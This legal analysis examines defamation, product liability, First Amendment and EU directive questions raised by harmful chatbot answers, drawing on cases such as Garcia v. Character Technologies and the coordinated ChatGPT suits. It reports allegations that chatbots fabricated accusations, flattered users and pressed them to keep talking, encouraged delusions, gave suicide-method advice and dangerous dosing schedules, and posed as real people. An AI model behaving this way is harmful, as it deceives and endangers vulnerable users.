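A warning can help an AI company show that readers did not take the statement as fact and that the company took care. OpenAI succeeded on both points in *Walters*, but it had much more to rely on than a disclaimer. ChatGPT had said that it could not open the document it then claimed to summarize. OpenAI's expert pointed to "contradictions and other red flags" in the output, according to the ABA Journal. Riehl also knew enough to recognize the mistake.

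Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI suggested a broader defense, that output is "probabilistic" and so can never be a statement of fact. This confuses how a sentence was produced with what it means. Readers see a sentence about a man stealing money, not the probabilities behind it. OpenAI's customers would also have little use for a research tool if they had to disregard every answer.

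Google made a similar but narrower argument against Keene, saying that its summaries carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and were only a starting point for research. Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches had shown no such notice. The judge left this dispute for later and assumed there had been no warning, so the decision does not settle whether a visible warning would have protected Google.

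The judge's reasons for distinguishing *Walters* suggest that a warning would have less effect on a search page. Riehl had deliberately asked an AI system to produce work for him. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact, and a summary with a citation appears to provide one. The judge also rejected the argument that a link to an accurate Wikipedia page cured the error, because many users would have no reason to open it. The Munich court took much the same view of links.

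In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams declined to consider Google's warnings because the record did not show their wording or whether the relevant users had seen them. The judge added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief would therefore matter less in Delaware than it did in Georgia, although a court could still ask whether a reasonable person would have believed the statement.

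A warning is even less useful as a defense once the company has been notified of an error. Warning everyone that mistakes are possible may be a sensible precaution against errors the company has not yet found, but it does not explain why the company left a known error in place. A warning would not excuse deliberate falsehood either. Starbuck claimed that Google had engineered the defamation on purpose, and Google cited no case in which a warning had defeated such a claim.

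The warning may also count against a user who repeats the accusation. The American Enterprise Institute defends *Walters*, arguing that it encourages developers to reduce errors and journalists to check chatbot output. A reporter who had read OpenAI's terms and printed the embezzlement story without checking it would struggle to argue that they had been careful.

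## When a harmful answer counts as a product defect in US law

A chatbot's answer can injure the person who reads it as well as the person it describes. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that in July 2026 a pastor sued over medical advice that he says led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

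People with injuries like these can claim negligence, but many also claim strict product liability so that they don't have to prove carelessness. They must then show that what they are suing over is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. EU legislation defines software as a product. In the United States, whether software is a product is mostly a question of state law, and judges disagree.

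### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

In 1988 two people went mushroom hunting and relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991).

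The court distinguished a book's ideas and expression, which are not a product, from its paper and print, which may be. A reader poisoned by the ink might therefore have a claim. Judge Sneed feared that under strict liability nobody would write about anything risky, such as beekeeping. As a compromise, the claimants proposed limiting strict liability to books of instructions for dangerous activities. The court refused because it saw no clear line between a book on exercising properly and one on living a good life.

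The mushroom hunters' better argument was that their book, like an aeronautical chart, depicted nature for people doing something dangerous. In four cases between 1981 and 1985, appeals courts had held that such charts were products. A chart that omits a mountain near a runway can kill people just as a faulty instrument can. All four cases involved the chart maker Jeppesen, and one, *Brocklesby v. United States* (Beezer, 1985), arose from a fatal airplane crash.

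Judge Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. This is not entirely convincing, since a guide that describes a deadly mushroom as edible fails in much the same way as a chart that omits a mountain. The distinction makes more sense if it is about how people use the two. A pilot reads a height off the chart and flies by it, whereas a mushroom hunter has to compare a description with the mushroom in her hand and judge whether they match.

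### Which side a chatbot's answer falls on

The court's only remark about software in *Winter* was that a program that fails "to yield the result for which it was designed" may also be a product, like a compass. This was an aside in a case about a book, so it does not bind later courts. It would help someone injured by a program that miscalculates a drug dose. It is less helpful against a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer did not design it to produce any particular result, and its advice about coping with grief, for example, is much closer to a book.

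The alleged tapering schedule falls somewhere between the two. It presumably told one patient how much medicine to take and when, and she could have followed it as a pilot follows a chart. OpenAI could instead compare it to a remedy in a nursing textbook. In 1988, a student who injured herself using such a remedy lost her case against the publisher, and *Winter* cites that decision with approval.

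Two parts of the reasoning in *Winter* apply poorly to AI developers. Putnam only distributed other people's words, whereas a developer trains the model that generates the answer. The mushroom hunters could also, in principle, have sued the book's authors, whereas a chatbot's answer has no author to sue. These differences matter most for negligence. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim too, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes, but a developer cannot easily claim the same excuse for its own system.

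The court's concern about discouraging useful information applies better to chatbots. If developers had to pay for every harmful health answer, even when they had been careful, they might stop their chatbots from discussing health. Claimants therefore tend to challenge how the developer built the system rather than the content of a particular answer.

### Two tests for a defective design

California courts use two tests for a design defect, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit (or risk-utility) test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove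 that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his chatbot conversations about self-harm were. According to Fortune (2025), they say the company let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of his safety.

Under the consumer expectations test, the family of such a user would argue that ordinary people expect a product sold to the public to react to a statement like that. The developer could answer that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology, and that some want a companion who keeps listening. The family's argument is stronger if the chatbot encouraged the user than if it only continued the conversation.

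Under the risk-benefit test, the simplest alternative design is to end the conversation, but that could leave a person in crisis alone. A better design might stop any role play, refuse to discuss methods, and put the user in touch with a crisis line or a trained person. Any such safeguard will sometimes interrupt a novelist, a nurse or a grieving friend, and a more sensitive one will do so more often. A jury would have to weigh those interruptions against the injuries the safeguard could prevent. If the Raines are right that OpenAI's systems had already detected the danger, the company cannot argue that detection was impossible, and only the burden of acting on it remains in dispute.

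National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that a safer alternative is difficult to prove because no programmer wrote the instruction that produced a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that developers do not know precisely why a generative system chooses certain words over others. This is a real obstacle for a claimant who says the developer should have trained the model differently. It matters less if the missing feature is a separate program that looks for signs of a crisis and interrupts. Engineers could run recorded conversations through such a program and count how often it steps in, without knowing why the model wrote what it did.

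### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He grew withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. This account comes from Garcia's complaint, which Judge Anne Conway had to assume was true at the pleading stage.

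Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability does not cover ideas. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the two precedents Judge Conway had to choose between. In 2002, a federal court dismissed a claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a stabbing, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Twenty years later, a Florida court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself.

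Judge Conway divided the complaint along the same line. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She acknowledged that conversations with the characters may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. Garcia had complained, for example, that the characters imitated human typing and hesitation, and that many insisted they were real people.

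The division between design and content works well for a feature such as an age check, which operates the same way whatever the characters say. It works less well for a chatbot designed to be affectionate, because the affection exists only in its words. The judge's reasoning could also be too broad, because every output depends on how the developer built the system and so almost any complaint about an answer could become one about design. A court could limit the reasoning by considering the proposed repair. If the repair would only remove a particular idea, the claim is about content. A crisis safeguard would still be a hard case, because it has to react to what the user and the chatbot write.

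Most of the defendants stayed in the case. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Judge Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Legal Newsline reports. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway kept them in the case for now, gave Garcia time to look for evidence that the company was their alter ego, and allowed them to raise the objection again after 90 days.

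Google objected that it had not made or distributed the app. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release it on safety grounds before they left to start their own company. Judge Conway held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app and helped to integrate it. She also accepted a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, since its own research into the dangers could show that it knew the app was defective. The component theory could affect any developer that helps another business build a product on its model. Renting out a model that works properly should not make its developer liable, because the component must be defective or its maker must take a substantial part in the integration.

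The judge also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The Ninth Circuit had refused to require warnings in *Winter*, because the publisher, Putnam, could not have warned readers about gaps in the book without investigating it. Putnam also did not need to say that it had not checked the text, because publishers do not have to guarantee accuracy. However, a company that has studied the dangers of its own chatbot already knows what to warn about.

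In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on January 7, 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. The settlement was reportedly part of a package that included similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's distinction between design and content. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like the one in this case might give claimants false hope.

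### Negligence without a product

A California case shows that claimants can win even if a judge rejects their product liability claims. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the claimants alleged that features of Instagram, YouTube and other social media platforms had addicted young users and caused depression, eating disorders and self-harm. According to SCOCAblog, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court had rejected all four product liability claims when she ruled on the companies' early objections in *Social Media Cases* (2023), because social media platforms are not tangible. She also thought that the two design tests would not work for something that everyone uses differently.

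The court let the claimants proceed with their claims in negligence, which it considered more adaptable to new technology. In November 2025 Judge Kuhl refused the companies' last request to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

Losing strict liability hurts a claimant less in a design case than in a case about an exploding bottle, because the risk-benefit test and negligence both depend on whether the benefits of a safer design outweighed its drawbacks. But in negligence the claimant must also prove that the company behaved unreasonably given what it knew or should have known at the time. That makes internal test results and safety complaints much more important, and it gives a company that tested carefully a defense it would not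 have under strict liability.

Other judges have been more willing to treat software as a product. The federal judge in the parallel social media litigation considered each feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms. In *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog supports this approach, arguing that a platform's features are mass-produced and work the same way for every user, even though each user sees different posts.

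That argument only partly applies to chatbots. A developer supplies the same model to millions of people, but each conversation is different, so Judge Kuhl's objection about varied use is stronger here than it was for social media. A claimant can best respond by focusing on a feature that every user receives, such as long-term memory or the lack of a crisis safeguard.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

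Twelve suits against OpenAI will test these arguments together. On February 3, 2026, a California judge coordinated them in San Francisco County Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

The petition for coordination covered the first eight suits, all involving the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. Five were about deaths, two of them of minors. The plaintiffs in the other three were adults who said ChatGPT had caused delusional disorders. All eight suits included claims of strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT stored intimate details, imitated human empathy, flattered users, mirrored their emotions, and pressed them to keep talking.

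Four of the suits also relied on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a claimant establish carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute. They cited a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Because that law requires intent, the claimants would have to prove that people at OpenAI had it, as with actual malice in defamation.

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review. The proceeding's official title, "Product Liability Cases", does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The February order paused all disputes over the adequacy of the complaints until a coordination judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. *Another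 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the proceeding. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether any claims are legally sound.

A federal ruling from April 2026 also left those questions open. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. First County Bank sued for Adams's estate in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state suit covered the same events. He refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, as the Daily Journal (2026) reports. He decided only that both cases could go on at once,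 though the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could suggest a ruling on the merits.

Some claimants can avoid the product question by alleging deception, because a company can deceive its customers whether it sells them a product or a service. Bernard and Hendrix explain that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety.

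### Causation and the user's own act

Claimants must also prove causation, whether they sue in negligence or strict liability. In California, they have to show that the defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects this test to be decisive for the negligence and wrongful death claims. A company will point to other causes, such as an illness that began before the user opened the app. Chat logs are unusually complete evidence of what the user wrote and how the chatbot answered, but not of what the user would have done without the chatbot.

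Causation is easier to argue if the chatbot contributed something specific. The Raines allege that ChatGPT advised their son on suicide methods and offered to help write a note. A family that complains only that the chatbot remained sympathetic and available has a harder case, because the family must show that interrupting the conversation or referring the user to help would have made a difference.

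Companies can also argue that a suicide is the user's own decision and breaks the chain of causation. Families respond that a safeguard against self-harm exists to prevent that act, so the act cannot excuse a company for lacking the safeguard. This response is strongest when the user is a child or has told the chatbot what he intends, because the danger is then easy to foresee. It is weaker when the user hides his intentions or presents them as fiction, although a developer can expect some users to do that.

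The connection is more remote when the user injures someone else. Three suits in a Florida federal court concern the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In one of them, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information about weapons and when the campus would be busiest. According to Rinkerman, the main design defect it alleges is that ChatGPT had no proper way to refer dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of "negligent entrustment", the theory that applies to someone who lends a dangerous object to a person unfit to handle it.

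OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies that ChatGPT is a product and says that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The argument about factual information is persuasive when the question is one any student might ask, such as when a campus is busy. It would be less persuasive if the same user had already described violent plans, because the system would then have had information about the motive as well as the question. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the requests to dismiss.

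A warning from a potential victim makes harm to others easier to foresee. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while the alleged victim's lawyer said the company had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was provisional and did not concern a product defect, but it shows that suspending one account is a practical precaution. A company that ignored a specific warning would struggle to argue that a later attack was unforeseeable.

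### Are outputs protected speech?

The First Amendment limits both government censorship and lawsuits over speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the amendment bars claims over harmful speech even when the speech allegedly leads to a suicide. Courts had dismissed similar suits over music, films and games, and the company said that "the medium makes no difference", as Courthouse News reports. The defendants also compared the chatbot characters to computer-controlled figures in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

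Judge Conway accepted part of this argument, holding that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech". But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The defendants had listed other protected media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech too. She left the question open, and the case settled before she could return to it. Some reports wrongly said that she had ruled that chatbot output is not speech.

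FIRE, an American free speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and argued in a brief that she had departed from a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. AEI worries that a final ruling against First Amendment protection would deter the development of AI tools. These critics have a good point about readers, who may value a political argument or an explanation of a disease whether or not a person composed it. The developer's claim to free expression is weaker because, as the Munich court said of Google's summary, the output expresses nobody's conviction.

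First Amendment protection for outputs would not necessarily defeat these lawsuits. A person whom a newspaper falsely accuses can recover damages by proving the necessary fault, even though the accusation is speech. If courts treated chatbot answers the same way, they might reject strict liability for what an answer says but allow negligence claims. *Winter* gives some support for rejecting strict liability but less for allowing negligence claims, because the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the First Amendment when it refused to impose a duty of care on Putnam.

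Claimants reply that they are challenging conduct rather than speech. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting makes this argument, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Focusing on design also helps claimants avoid Section 230. The argument is convincing for an age check or a reminder to take a break, neither of which suppresses any idea. It is less convincing for a duty to cut off conversations about a subject, because a company that feared liability might apply that duty too broadly and turn away adults who want to talk frankly about suicidal thoughts.

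The epilepsy suit shows that the design argument is weak when the answer itself is the danger. The parents could say that ChatGPT should have refused to write a tapering schedule, but that is a complaint about what it told their daughter. To win in strict liability, they would probably have to persuade a court that the schedule was more like Jeppesen's charts than Putnam's mushroom guide. Otherwise they would need to prove that OpenAI was careless in letting ChatGPT give such advice.

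## The European Union's strict liability for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage that their defective products cause. Its definition of a product includes software, so someone injured by an AI's health answer will no longer have to persuade a court that software is a product. The directive does not clearly settle whether a harmful answer is a defect in the software or only wrong information.

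Suppose a woman with a fever asks a health app how much paracetamol she can take. A German company sells the app under its own brand, but the app runs on a language model the company rents from an American developer. The app's answer is eight grams a day, twice the usual adult maximum. She takes that much for several days, and it damages her liver.

### Where and when the new rules apply

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and claimants then sue under those laws. The deadline is December 9, 2026. Less than four months before it, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the fall, and Reed Smith found no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its act on October 8 and the government published it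 on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4.

A directive by itself cannot impose duties on a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person therefore has to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Before a correction, the text said after December 9. Because the old directive covers only products that reached the market before December 9, neither law would have covered products launched on that day.

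An older app can still come under the new rules if its manufacturer substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can do this. If the German company launched its app in 2025 as a symptom diary and added dosage advice in 2027, the woman could probably sue under the new law.

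### Which software, and which companies

The directive covers the software whether it runs on the woman's phone or on a distant server, and whether or not she paid for it, as long as the company supplied it in the course of business. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A supplier loses this exemption by charging for the software, or by using people's personal data for anything beyond improving its security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer project's free model into a commercial app, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for the model's defects.

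A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. The German company is therefore the app's manufacturer even though it did not train the model. The American developer is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the app defective. The woman can claim her whole loss from either company and leave them to divide it. The developer has a defense if the defect lies in the app's design or in the German company's instructions, such as an instruction that the model never mention the package leaflet.

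Because the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the business that imported the model or the developer's authorized representative. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

A deployer that only uses someone else's AI system is usually not a manufacturer. Januschewsky concludes that a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT remains responsible for mistakes in them under the existing rules, rather than as a manufacturer. A clinic that recommended the health app to the woman would be in a similar position. If the clinic offered the app under its own name, it would count as the manufacturer.

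### Defects in software that keeps changing

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The court considers what the public may expect rather than what this user expected, as under the American consumer expectations test. It also considers how the company presented the product and how people can be expected to use it, including some careless use. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI makes mistakes would help this company less than OpenAI's warnings helped OpenAI against Mark Walters.

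The company could argue that nobody expects a language model to be right every time. This argument is fair for a general-purpose chatbot but less convincing for an app sold to give health advice, which people can reasonably expect not to double a limit printed on the package. The directive does not set an acceptable error rate, so the courts will have to work one out.

Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The lawmakers explain that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

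Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the app gave the correct dose until an update in March, the company is liable for the overdose in April. The woman cannot prove a defect just by showing that a later version is safer, so correcting the app does not by itself count against the company.

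Manufacturers have another defense if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. An AI company might argue that nobody could have discovered this particular answer in advance. That argument could succeed if a court regards the defect as one rare response to one wording of a question. But if the defect is the model's tendency to invent numbers, researchers have known about it for years. Member states may restrict the defense, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

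### Krone and the wrong dose of horseradish

On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper published a column recommending a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept the poultice on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

The reader lost her strict liability claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that a defect must lie in a product's inherent characteristics. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. Because the advice concerned horseradish rather than how to use a newspaper, it did not make the newspaper defective. The publisher, the printer and the author therefore escaped strict liability, though the reader could still try to prove fault. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper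 a product?* (2021) adds that the court rejected the idea that the service had become part of the physical newspaper.

*Krone* interpreted the 1985 directive, but the new one contains a similar limit. One of its recitals, which are introductory paragraphs explaining a law's purpose, states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. Recitals guide judges but cannot override the binding articles, and the article defining a product includes software without mentioning an exception for text the software generates.

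The health app's maker would argue that the woman was harmed, like the horseradish reader, by believing a sentence. If an e-book with the same wrong dose creates no strict liability, it seems odd that an app should. The company could add that the directive treats digital manufacturing files, such as the design for a 3D-printed part, as products, but a machine carries out those files automatically, whereas the woman read the answer and decided to follow it. On this view, an app is defective if it sends a wrong dose straight to an insulin pump, but not if it only displays that dose on a screen.

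The woman would reply that the app's software generates the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries articles that someone else wrote, so its paper and ink can be sound even when the advice is wrong. The recital that excludes information also states that software can cause damage "through its execution", and another states that manufacturers are expected to design algorithms that prevent hazardous behavior. That expectation would mean little for a health assistant if its answers did not count, because giving answers is almost all it does.

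She can also argue from the directive's treatment of digital services. A service that a product needs in order to work can be a component of that product, and the lawmakers' examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information, yet the manufacturer can be liable if it is defective. The company can answer that the data only feeds a larger product, while the dose is the finished result. But the example shows that the lawmakers did not intend to exclude everything that could be called information.

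Her case is stronger if the app calculated or invented the dose than if it accurately repeated a misprint from a medical website, because in the second case the software worked properly and the error was in the source. Courts may therefore have to find out where a wrong number came from, much as they might under Section 230. No court has yet ruled on this point under the new law. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary on *Krone* in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the result but not all of the court's arguments.

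### Injuries, property and data, but not reputation

If the answer counts as a defect, the woman's liver damage is covered. She can recover her medical costs and lost wages, as well as damages for pain if her national law allows them. The directive permits no cap on the amount, and the company cannot exclude its liability in the app's terms.

Personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. This could cover the kind of delusional disorder that some California claimants blame on ChatGPT, though claimants would still have to address whether the chatbot's output counts as information.

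The directive also covers the loss of data not used for work and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. If a defective app makes a laptop that an architect uses both for work and privately overheat and fail, she can claim for the laptop but not for the work drawings stored on it. Januschewsky notes that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

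Only human beings can claim for their own losses, and pure financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough by themselves. If the app had persuaded the woman to buy worthless shares instead of too many pills, she would have no claim under the directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise strictly liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

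The directive does not cover damage to reputation. The Munich publishers could not have used it against Google, because they are businesses and because the false accusation injured their reputation rather than anyone's body, property or data. An individual who became clinically depressed after a chatbot's false accusation might try to claim for the illness, but not for the damage to their reputation.

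### Evidence and presumptions

The woman still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. The company holds most of the evidence she needs, so the directive gives her a right to request it once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible. A screenshot of the answer and her hospital records should be enough. The court can then order the company to disclose its records of the conversation, its tests of dosage questions, earlier complaints and its update history. It can also order the company to compile the material in a form she can understand.

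The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and must be able to protect trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence from her too, such as medical records that might show an earlier liver disease. Even with these limits, the duty to disclose is a large change in countries where parties rarely have to hand over documents. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes further than its existing rules, according to Reed Smith.

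The court must presume that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the woman shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Such a rule can include a requirement that a product keep logs. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, are not yet in force. The second ground will therefore help her less for now if the rule she needs comes from that Act.

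An obvious malfunction during ordinary use also creates a presumption of defect. The lawmakers' example is an exploding glass bottle. The woman could argue that an app that recommends twice the maximum dose has malfunctioned just as obviously. The company would say that the app worked as designed and gave a wrong answer. Her argument seems better, since anyone can check the answer against the package, but it would not work for advice that doctors disagree about.

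Causation should be easier for her to prove. Once she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Liver damage is a typical effect of too much paracetamol. The company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that she took the pills before she opened the app.

If claimants still face excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect or the causal link once they show that it is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. The woman may not need this presumption, because the wrong answer in her case is plain to see. It would matter more to someone who says that months of conversation with a chatbot made a mental illness worse. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties",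 and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

The court can reduce or refuse her compensation if she was partly to blame. The company would point to the limit printed on the package, and she could answer that she consulted a health app because she expected it to account for that limit. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

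### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, and proposed it in September 2022. Courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a provider's fault had caused the damage, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes. A revised version in July 2024 would have increased the responsibility of businesses that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

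In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the proposal's prospects were already poor, because governments had shown little interest and many people doubted that Europe needed it alongside the new product rules. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025.

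Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have produced fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is an odd reason to leave the subject to 27 national laws, which are already fragmented. The directive's overlap with product liability is a better reason, but that overlap covers only injuries and damage to property or private data.

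Most other claims against AI companies in Europe therefore still fall under national fault rules. These include claims for lost money or a damaged reputation, claims by businesses, and claims against a deployer that is not a manufacturer. The claimant's access to evidence and the burden of proof vary by country.

The argument has since revived. Stanciuc reports that in a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The AI Act does impose duties on companies, and breaching them may help to show fault. But regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing it, and a fine paid to a public authority does not compensate the person who was hurt.

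The proposal's withdrawal could matter even to the woman who took too much paracetamol. If a court followed *Krone* and treated the app's answer as information, she would lose her strict liability claim and the disclosure rules and presumptions that come with it. She would have to show that the German company or the American developer had been careless, perhaps by never testing the app on common medicines. The proposal might have given her access to records of any testing. Without it, she would depend on German law for that access.

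## When a machine's words bind the business that runs it

When a wrong answer from an AI costs someone money but injures no one, product liability law is usually no help. But if the answer came from a business the customer was dealing with, such as an airline or a car dealer, the customer may be able to hold the business to it. Courts first developed the rules for this before chatbots existed, for machines that could not compose text.

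### Ticket machines and insurance computers

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park and was later injured there, partly because of the company's negligence. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries. Lord Denning held that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by using it. The contract was therefore complete before the driver could read the ticket, and the exclusion came too late. He added that a customer's protests to the machine would have no effect.

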